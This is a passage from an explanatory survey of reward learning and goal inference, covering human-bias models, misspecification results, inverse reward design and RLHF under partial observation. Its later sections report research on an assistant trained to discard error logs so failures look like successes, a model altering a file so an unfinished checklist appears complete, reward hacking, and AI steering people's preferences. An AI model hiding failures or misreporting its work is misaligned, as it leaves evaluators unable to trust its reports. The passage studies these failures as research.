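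### Why unlimited data is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a related argument in 2015. He imagined having a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with no limits on its speed. The task is to use them to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and thought it was still far from solved.

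Christiano argued that a system can drive as well as a good driver by copying one, and that a more accurate copy is better. To do better than people, the system must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Training it to predict behaviour more accurately doesn't teach it this, because a perfect prediction includes the mistakes. He therefore regarded the model of human error as the main part of the problem, and thought it was unlikely to be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city.

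Steinhardt and Evans give an example of a theory that predicts a person's behaviour correctly but gets his goal wrong. Bob smokes and would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations, but most people would not want Bob's assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

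They also point out that an assumption about goals can enter before inference starts. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, a learner must first determine whether the blow was a choice. Using a standard program for recognising actions in video settles that question, even if nobody has considered it.

Both arguments assume that there is something the person really wants, which a later section questions. They suggest that better prediction won't automatically solve goal inference, but they don't show that goal inference is hopeless.

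### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how few extra assumptions a learner needs in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes only random error can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

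They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This is already a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks, and it does not exclude the anti-rational explanation. So they added one of two further assumptions:

- **Known goals:** the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.
- **Near-optimality:** the person is close to rational.

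Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. When they know the person's goals in some tasks, they train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. They then keep the network fixed and, in each new task, adjust the reward function until the network's output matches what the person did. When they instead assume the person is near-optimal, they first train the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjust the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

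The people in the experiment were also simulated. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of person: an optimal planner, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners, one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that made random errors, for 12 in all. Each learner saw 8,000 demonstrations, and the known-goals learner was told the goal in 7,000 of them. The score is the reward that an optimal planner earns by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted a person's moves after the walls on the grid had changed.

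| Method | Score, average of all 12 | Score, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Network trained to assume random error | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network trained to assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
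| Exact planning, assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The learner without the near-optimal start predicted the optimal person's moves better than any other method, but the goal it inferred was almost worthless. Exact planning inferred the best goal and made the worst predictions. Prediction scores were low overall because several moves are often equally good in these grids. One would expect this pattern from Christiano's argument, and the results show it about as clearly as a small simulation can.

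Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the biases helps, but that the benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with an approximate network. That holds for the six people who made no random errors. Exact planning scored higher than both learned planners for all six, even though it did not account for the biases that five of them had. With random errors added, exact planning fell below 10% for two people and below 50% for two more, while the learned planners never scored below 75%. Real people make random errors, so the comparison without such errors probably understates the benefit of learning, although exact planning that allowed for them might have done as well as the learned planners.

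A bigger worry is how to find 7,000 tasks with known goals. Calibrating β raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The near-optimality assumption avoids this difficulty, but the assumption is least safe in the cases Christiano cared about, where people are far from good at the task.

### How wrong the human model may be

Every model of human behaviour is wrong somewhere, so it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred goal is useless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for a learner with unlimited data, using two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true one does.

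A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error by either standard. By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates anyone who, in every situation, sometimes takes each action but takes the best one most often. This covers many kinds of clumsiness, but not Alice at the door of the donut store if her real goal is the café, because the mistake is then her most likely action. By the stronger standard, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

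This is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a wrong β raised regret, because the two results rest on different amounts of data. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited observations of one person's policy, so a wrong β only rescales the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had just five demonstrations, and with so few, a wrong β also determines how far a single mistake moves the learner's beliefs.

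None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct goal, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies the same way. However close the assumed γ is to the true one, the error can reach 0.5, which they describe as very large.

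Potential shaping is the reason. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can't distinguish two reward functions that differ by 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) on each move from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number of any size to each state. If the person's true factor is 0.91, only a difference of 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would cancel, so a difference of 0.01Φ(s′) remains. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, that is 10 points for every visit to that state, enough to outweigh a goal whose rewards are around 1. They prove a similar result for small errors about the effects of actions, and show that a tiny change in the observed policy can correspond to a large change in the goal, for any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the goal.

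These results are about guarantees, and they allow goals that no real person is likely to have. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the list of candidate goals might avoid some of these problems, as long as the true goal stays on the list. For example, if only one kind of move ever earns a reward, a wrong γ does no harm because γ no longer affects which policy is best.

Experiments are a little more encouraging. *Human irrationality* (2021) covers simulated people with many different biases. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises its results: a wrong human model can lead to large errors in the inferred goal, but a less wrong model leads to smaller ones. A bias that the learner knows about can even help. In one example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person avoids a hole whatever her goal is, so her path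 reveals nothing about that goal. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

### Building a goal out of conflicting preferences

If inference needs normative assumptions, someone has to state them, which Stuart Armstrong tried to do in a 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) discusses this agenda, which aims to produce a single utility function (a reward function over whole states of the world) for one person at one time. The procedure has roughly six steps, and Armstrong presents it as constructing the function rather than discovering it.

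1. **Find partial preferences.** These are comparisons in a person's own mental models that vary one thing and keep the rest fixed, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". Each has a weight for how strongly she feels it. Counting them as her preferences is the central normative assumption. It gets round the theorem because a mental model is not behaviour, but it requires someone to work out what in her brain stands for "rich".
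2. **Fill the gaps with short questions.** She will have no ready view on most things, and long questioning could create views that she didn't have. Armstrong therefore allows only brief hypothetical questions, and gives less weight to answers about extreme situations.
3. **Generalise.** Machine learning groups similar preferences and extends them to new cases, so a fear of mugging might become a dislike of violence in general.
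4. **Weigh and add.** The procedure puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up. Where two conflict, the heavier one counts for more, and a compromise may score best.
5. **Apply preferences about preferences.** "I want to be less vain" lowers the weight of vain wishes. Preferences about the person's own identity may need a separate rule, so that a gain elsewhere can't easily buy them off.
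6. **Apply preferences about the procedure.** Someone may want simple principles to count for more, and this changes how the earlier steps work.

Suppose the manager from the first section gives short summaries a weight of 3 and complete ones a weight of 5. Her answers about length never vary, but her answers about completeness have a standard deviation of 3. Simple addition favours the complete summary by 5 to 3. For step 6, *Full toy model for preference learning*, a worked example of the agenda, considers a rule that first subtracts each standard deviation from its weight. Completeness then drops to 2, and the short summary wins by 3 to 2, even though her preferences haven't changed.

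The toy model, in which a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, raises several such choices. The robot has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and one anywhere else. A default rule gives both situations the same average value, which makes the robot value having eggs at some places on the belt. This makes no sense, but a preference that only the bins should matter happens to remove the problem. When purple cubes arrive, there are three plausible ways to extend the robot's goal to them. Before the work begins, the robot doesn't mind whether it or a second robot does the sorting, but halfway through it wants to do at least its share, so the procedure has to determine which attitude counts.

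Each such rule is a value judgement. Subtracting the standard deviation favours settled wishes over ambivalent ones, and people are ambivalent about some of the things they care about most. Armstrong lets the person's own preferences about the procedure change the rules. But the designers still have to choose a rule for combining those preferences, and Armstrong uses the standard procedure, even when the preferences contradict it.

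Adding everything up also assumes a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions ignore the possibility that some human values are incommensurable. If no amount of money corresponds to a friendship, the weights in step 4 do not measure anything, and the designers have to invent them. Armstrong defends the single function on practical grounds, arguing that an AI that can modify itself is more likely to keep a utility function unchanged than a looser set of preferences, and that a utility function is easier to move from one system to another.

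Armstrong hopes the details won't matter much, because any version that includes people's strong and widely shared preferences, such as not killing everyone, should avoid disaster. This is plausible for outcomes that nearly everyone recognises as terrible. It helps much less with the manager's summary, where both answers are acceptable and the rule decides which one she gets. People may also reject the result just because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggests involving them in building the function, but adds that designers who are confident the function is safe might want the AI to subtly steer people's preferences towards it. Whether such steering counts as an override, as defined in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, depends on the person's true reward function, which the procedure was supposed to supply.

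## A reward function that omits a hazard its designer did not foresee

An engineer who writes a reward function for a robot states the goal directly instead of leaving it to be inferred from behaviour, but she writes it with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where possible. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and her reward function works well on both. When the robot comes to a patch of lava, it drives in, because the shortest route goes through the lava and her reward function has no penalty for it.

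In the environments the designer had in mind, adding a heavy penalty for lava to the reward function would not have changed how the robot drove. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended goal and interpret it in light of the environments it was written for. They call this inference inverse reward design.

### What a written reward is evidence of

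The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces in her training environment is good by her own standards. Let r̃ be the reward function she wrote and r a candidate for the one she intended. V(r̃, r) is the value, measured by r, of what the robot does in the training environment when it follows r̃. The likelihood is then

P(r̃ | r) = exp(β · V(r̃, r)) / Z(r), where Z(r) = Σ exp(β · V(r̃′, r))

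The sum runs over every reward function r̃′ that she could have written, and β sets how good she is at writing them. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) · P(r)

This is the same Boltzmann-rational model, which treats the written reward as a choice from a set of options, just as reward-rational choice treats corrections and instructions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) specifies that the learner must already know the written reward, the options the designer had, and how the robot would behave under the reward she chose, leaving only the intended reward unknown.

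Suppose the designer's training map has two routes to the target, one across six cells of dirt and the other across four cells of grass. She can write a reward that keeps the robot on the dirt or one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the first. β is 1, and three candidate goals have equal prior probabilities. The goals also differ in how they value red terrain, which does not occur on her map.

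| Candidate goal | Dirt cell | Grass cell | Red cell | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance she writes this reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: avoid grass, red is lava | −1 | −2 | −20 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 47% |
| B: avoid grass, red is treasure | −1 | −2 | +20 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 47% |
| C: grass is fine, red is worth nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |

Her reward function is good evidence against C, since a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have sent the robot across it. It doesn't help distinguish A from B, because they differ only on things that aren't on her map.

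The omission would be evidence about what she wanted if her map had included red terrain. Suppose the map had offered a short route of two dirt cells and one red cell, and a detour of eight dirt cells, and she had written a reward that sent the robot over the red cell. The probability of A would then fall below one in a million.

### Planning for the worst candidate

The robot now faces the same choice on a new map, where the designer never tested it. Her written reward gives red cells a value of 0, so the short route is worth −2 and the detour −8. A robot that follows this reward takes the short route.

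Averaging over the posterior doesn't help. The average value of a red cell is also 0, since A and B cancel out, and the robot again takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is the same as planning with a single reward function, the mean of the distribution, so the uncertainty has no effect. They have the robot choose the route ξ that does best under the worst candidate:

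best route = argmax over ξ of (min over r of r(ξ))

The short route is worth −22 under A, 18 under B and −2 under C. The detour is worth −8 under all three. The short route's worst case is −22 and the detour's is −8, so the robot takes the detour.

This rule has a flaw that ordinary planning doesn't. Adding a constant to all the values under one candidate doesn't change which route that candidate favours, but it can change which candidate is the worst. Suppose the robot measures everything relative to the short route, which then scores 0 under every candidate. The detour scores 14 under A, −26 under B and −6 under C. Its worst case is now −26, compared with 0 for the short route, so the robot drives into the lava to avoid missing the treasure.

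The rule therefore needs a reference point. One option is the robot's starting state, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. Another is the typical behaviour that the written reward produced in training, which makes the robot fall back on what is familiar. The second worked best in the paper's tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. Picking the worst candidate separately for each step was also safer than picking one for the whole route, because the robot works with a limited sample of candidates, which may not include one that is pessimistic about every unfamiliar terrain at once.

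### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They scored the method by the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that agreed everywhere in training, but at test time one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A reward that relies on the first sensor sends the robot to the lava. This is a small model of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way the designer didn't want. The cautious robot can't tell from the training maps which sensor the designer cared about, so it prefers a target that both sensors recognise. In both versions, it entered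 lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward.

The harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. When the written reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 samples of these numbers, the method worked about as well as in the simple versions. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the label.

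The classifier result shows that the method needs the robot's sensors to distinguish lava from targets. A lava cell that the classifier labels as target looks like any other target, and the posterior has no uncertainty about targets. The candidate rewards must also be able to express the intended goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use weighted sums of features as rewards, and they note that if the features were a cell's red, green and blue colour values, probably no such sum would represent the goal well.

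The normalising sum Z(r) is also hard to compute. It keeps a candidate reward from looking probable just because it gives every route a high reward. But each term requires planning what the robot would do under a different written reward, and there may be infinitely many terms. One approximation uses a random sample of written rewards, and the other sums over possible routes instead. In the second, the robot in effect works out how it would have driven in training under the written reward, treats that driving as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

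Caution can also make a robot miss rewards. If the red cell is treasure, the robot in the example gives up 26 points by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. A robot that often meets unfamiliar things could end up doing very little.

### One reward for each environment

No person wrote a reward function in these experiments. In the published NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one reviewer asked for a realistic problem with a reward obtained from a human, and another asked what to do about the prior. Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a study that partly meets the first request. Thirty people used sliders to set the rewards for five grid maps, once with a separate reward function for each map and once with a single function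 that had to work on all five.

Reward functions written for different maps may contradict each other if the robot takes them literally. For example, one might give grass a reward of −2 and another −5. Inverse reward design treats each function as evidence about good behaviour on the map it was written for, and both may mean that the robot should go round the lawn. The learner multiplies their likelihoods, as it would for any other signals.

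People worked faster and found rewards easier to write when they wrote a separate one for each situation, and the combined result had lower regret on 100 new maps. These results are encouraging, but the participants were not expressing their own goals. The experimenters showed them the route that the true reward would produce on every map and asked them to reproduce it, so they already knew what good behaviour looked like.

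### Asking about what the teaching left out

A robot that is unsure about the red cell could ask its designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to using their posterior well. Choosing the questions is difficult because people will answer only a few.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies the same problem in demonstrations, which can also leave things out. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. Their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), gives each feature of the task its own rationality coefficient. If the coefficient for "distance to people" is near zero, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever weight the person gives that distance, much as the designer's reward was equally probable under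 A and B. The earlier method asked the person for more demonstrations, while the new one asks her to choose between two paths, which is less work.

Before asking, the robot sorts the features into three groups and adjusts its beliefs about each:

- **Well taught:** it keeps what the demonstrations suggest.
- **Underspecified:** it discards what they suggest and starts with no opinion.
- **Irrelevant,** such as the distance to an apple on the table: it assumes a weight near zero.

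Variation in the demonstrations reveals the underspecified features, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The robot then asks the person to compare two paths, chosen so that her answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all the uncertainty is now about the distance to people, so the paths will differ in that distance. The robot can also tell her what it is uncertain about and ask her to focus on that when she compares the paths.

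Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and a coffee cup near a laptop, using ten demonstrations in which one or two features were underspecified. Compared with standard question selection, adjusting the robot's beliefs raised the true reward of its highest-ranked paths by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of task and missing features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations did not account for the distance to the person or whether the utensil pointed at them. Adjusting only the irrelevant features helped less. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding misleading evidence, which the standard method must use its first questions to correct.

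In simulation, when one feature was underspecified, explanations improved the result for the first few questions and then made it worse. The answers showed that distance to people mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with the laptop, and the weight on distance to people grew as the weight on the laptop shrank.

Twelve people then answered ten questions in each setting in a user study of the coffee task. The adjusted beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload. However, explanations did not significantly change how well people felt they could express what the robot needed to learn, and people showed no clear preference for them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named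 feature over the others, a problem that also appeared in simulation.

The study tested the robot's questions but not its ability to identify which features were underspecified, because the robot received the correct list. When the simulated robot wrongly listed a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse position. The robot can also ask only about features it already has, so it will not ask about a hazard such as lava if none of those features represents it.

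### Repairing a reward after it fails

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward worked well in at least one environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) drop this assumption in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In one of their test cases, the designer of a motorway control system rewards high average speed. The self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles can't join and slow the traffic.

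Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The system first learns the best policy it can for the current reward. Raters then compare that policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which might imitate a few human drivers. The system fits g to the raters' choices and repeats the process.

Many different corrections to the written reward would fit the raters' choices. Suppose the written reward gives 10 to blocking the ramp and 6 to ordinary driving, and raters prefer ordinary driving. The system could raise the 6 or lower the 10. The training objective favours lowering the 10, because reward hacking usually happens when the reward for some bad behaviour is too high. It also discourages changes wherever the written reward already agrees with the raters. Both effects weaken over time, so the method can still correct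 a reward that is too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small gardening game. After two rounds, it was clearly ahead of the alternatives in three of them and level with the best alternative in traffic. By the end, it beat the reference policy in all four and matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. However, the raters were simulated. Their choices were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model using the true reward, so they had no systematic biases and could judge a whole episode at once.

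The two approaches suit different hazards. Cautious planning can keep a robot out of lava it has never seen before. Reward repair requires the system to misbehave first so that raters can object, which is acceptable in a simulator as long as the simulator includes the lava.

### When raters say why

A comparison may also fail to show which difference the rater cared about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model that has learned to prefer red fits all her choices, so more comparisons of the same kind would not correct it, and it will pick the wrong box when the colours are swapped.

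Their remedy is to have the rater add a short reason, such as "the box is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which defines a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent behaviour. The method splits the representation φ of each behaviour into a part along that direction and a remainder:

part along the reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

Training requires the first part to explain the rater's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder to add the same amount to both options' rewards. Colour then can't explain the preference unless the model has mixed it into the direction for size.

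Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated robots handling two cubes, then swapped the colours. For picking up the larger cube, a model trained on two tasks without reasons chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the stricter version with reasons. The difference was greater when the models worked from camera images. Without reasons, accuracy was 16.7%, so the model was mostly following colour. With reasons, accuracy was 70.7%, and it rose to 96% when training covered four tasks. However, in the four-task experiment without images, reasons slightly lowered accuracy for pulling the cube.

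Accuracy on the picking task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Varying the wording of the reasons raised accuracy from 82% to 86.7%, so the model had not just memorised one sentence.

All of these reasons were synthetic. In the cube experiments, the same rule was used to choose the larger cube and generate the explanation, so the explanation was always true and named the feature that mattered. People may instead give a reason that sounds good or mention only one of several considerations. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and suggest asking for them only where they would be most informative.

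## An evaluator who sees only part of what the system did

An evaluator, the person who rates a system's work, may have a clear goal and still reward the wrong behaviour because they can't see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns from such a person. In their main example, the evaluator sees only the log of an assistant that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards.

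Once the driver is in place, the assistant has three options:

- **Stop.** The log shows the driver and nothing else.
- **Install CUDA with normal logging.** The log shows either a success or an error.
- **Install CUDA and discard error messages.** The log still shows a success, but a failure leaves no trace.

The driver is worth 1 to the evaluator. A working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, which is 1 in the figures below. The totals are 1 for stopping, 11 for a success, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one.

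A log that shows only the driver has two possible explanations, since the assistant may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. Lang and colleagues describe the evaluator's belief with a probability B(s | o) for each course of events s, given the observation o. The evaluator judges the log by its average value under that belief:

apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Here G(s) is the return, the total reward for what happened. The evaluator's choices between logs follow the Bradley-Terry model, with apparent values in place of true ones. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it assigns the apparent value to what the assistant actually did. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, and a log that depends only on what happened, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one with the highest average apparent value.

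The table lists each option's true and apparent values in two situations. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows only the driver.

| After installing the driver | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
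| Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, a hidden failure has an apparent value of −2, the average of 1 and −5, while an honest failure has an apparent value of −4. Discarding errors therefore has the highest apparent value, and RLHF trains the assistant to do it. Suspicion above 5/(5 + r) would prevent this. That threshold is 83% here, and would be 50% if the evaluator disliked hidden failures more and r were 5. In simulations, the learned behaviour switched at exactly this threshold.

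Suspicion causes a different problem in the second situation, where CUDA is unlikely to work. The assistant should stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so RLHF trains it to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to leave the errors visible. Stopping is best whenever the chance of success is below one in three, yet standard RLHF never trains the assistant to stop unless success is impossible. Attempting the installation and discarding any errors always looks better to the evaluator, because the log shows either a success or the same thing it would show if the assistant had stopped.

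### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the two failures through the evaluator's errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Each error is averaged over what a policy does. The definitions of both failures compare a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true value.

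- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference but a lower true value.

Discarding errors is deceptive inflation. The doomed installation is overjustification, because the assistant makes a real sacrifice to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it documenting last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

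The second example shows that honest extra information can also be a waste. The assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the assistant can request a long report that the evaluator would prefer not to read. If the evaluator sees a short log and doubts that NumPy was installed, RLHF teaches the assistant to produce the long report. If the evaluator too readily assumes that it was installed, RLHF teaches the assistant to skip the installation.

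The theorem about these failures has three conditions. What happened must fully determine what the evaluator sees, the truly best policy must not be among those that RLHF considers best, and the policy that RLHF selects must not be among the truly best. Under these conditions, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a short piece of bookkeeping:

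apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy and a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This larger gap requires either more overestimation or less underestimation. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception from philosophy, the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and their theorem requires no intention to mislead. The theorem does not establish how often RLHF picks a wrong policy in practice. An evaluator who knew exactly which policy was running, and reasoned perfectly about it, would judge it correctly on average without looking at the log. Real evaluators are far from this, and small demonstrations of the problem exist. *Modeling Human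 Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model altered a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete.

### What feedback still reveals when the belief is known

Suppose the learner knows B exactly, so it no longer mistakes apparent value for true value. Feedback then determines the return function up to an added constant, which is harmless, and up to any change G′ that the evaluator could never notice:

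Σ B(s | o) · G′(s) = 0 for every observation o

The change must also be one that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, these changes can alter which policy is best. As in the general identifiability problem, more feedback of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether the assistant discards errors or logs them, and its true value is 11 in both cases. If an evaluator who sees that log considers the two cases equally likely, feedback determines only that their values average 11. A learner could also conclude that success is worth 21 with errors discarded and 1 with errors logged. If the installation succeeds half the time, discarding errors would then be worth 8 on average and logging them −1.5. The assistant would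 learn to hide failures even though the learner had modeled the evaluator's belief correctly.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the evaluator also can't tell two outcomes apart there. Rewards belong to individual states, and every state involved in stopping after Python also appears in logs that have only one explanation, so the learner can work out the value of stopping separately. Suppose that value is set to 0, and the evaluator gives a 10% chance to a silent success and judges the short log to be worth 0.5. A silent success must then be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

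Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases, two for each example, with r set to 1 and the evaluator's exact choice probabilities as training data. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them.

| Case | Standard RLHF | RLHF that accounts for the belief | Best policy found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50% | Discards errors | Discards errors | No |
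| CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90% | Installs with errors logged | Stops | Yes |
| NumPy, evaluator 90% sure of a silent success | Skips NumPy | Installs with normal logging | Yes |
| NumPy, evaluator 10% sure of a silent success | Installs with long report | Installs with normal logging | Yes |

They attribute the success in the second case to luck. That case has the same ambiguity as the first, so some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly would have led to a bad policy. All ten training runs ended with the same policy, so the luck was in the training procedure, which happened to settle on a return function that led to the right behaviour. The two NumPy cases are better evidence for the method because their feedback determines the answer.

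The learner will never know a real person's belief exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's result for the discount factor, where a tiny error could ruin the inferred goal. If there is ambiguity, though, accounting for the belief can do harm. In one example Lang and colleagues constructed, a return function that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

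### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

A probability for every possible course of events is manageable when there are eight of them. Nobody reading a log of several thousand lines forms such a belief. Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, higher-level properties such as "the ball is in the robot's hand". Each course of events has a true strength for every feature, and the evaluator has a believed strength for it:

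true value = Σ true strength × worth of the feature

judged value = Σ believed strength × worth of the feature

An example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a learner accounts for their belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping and none of it to hovering. The same formulas cover people who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof and is still wrong about whether it is correct.

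The ambiguity now depends on which combinations of features the evaluator believes occurred. Suppose she assumes that whenever the robot holds the ball, it holds it gently. The learner can then infer the combined value of "held" and "gentle" from her feedback, but not the value of each, so it can't tell how she would feel about a crushing grip. Her feedback on one clip in which she believes, even wrongly, that the hand is crushing the ball would resolve this. In general, the ambiguity disappears when the combinations she believes occurred span, in the linear-algebra sense, all those that can occur.

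The learner also needs to know the evaluator's features, and no one has a list of them. Lang and Forré show that a substitute belief model is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest, but do not test, building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, since researchers have found simple linear maps from such representations to concepts people recognise. A richer substitute is more likely to cover the evaluator's features, but her feedback must then determine the worth of more features, which makes ambiguity harder to avoid.

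### A clip that ends before the crash

Even an evaluator who sees everything in a recording may have to guess what happens after it ends. RLHF for robots and games usually asks people to compare short clips of behaviour, and the standard model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before it hits. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward by the time the clips end, so the standard model makes the strange prediction that people will prefer the first clip.

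They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, the value lost through the choices made in it. When actions have predictable effects, this is

regret of a clip = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

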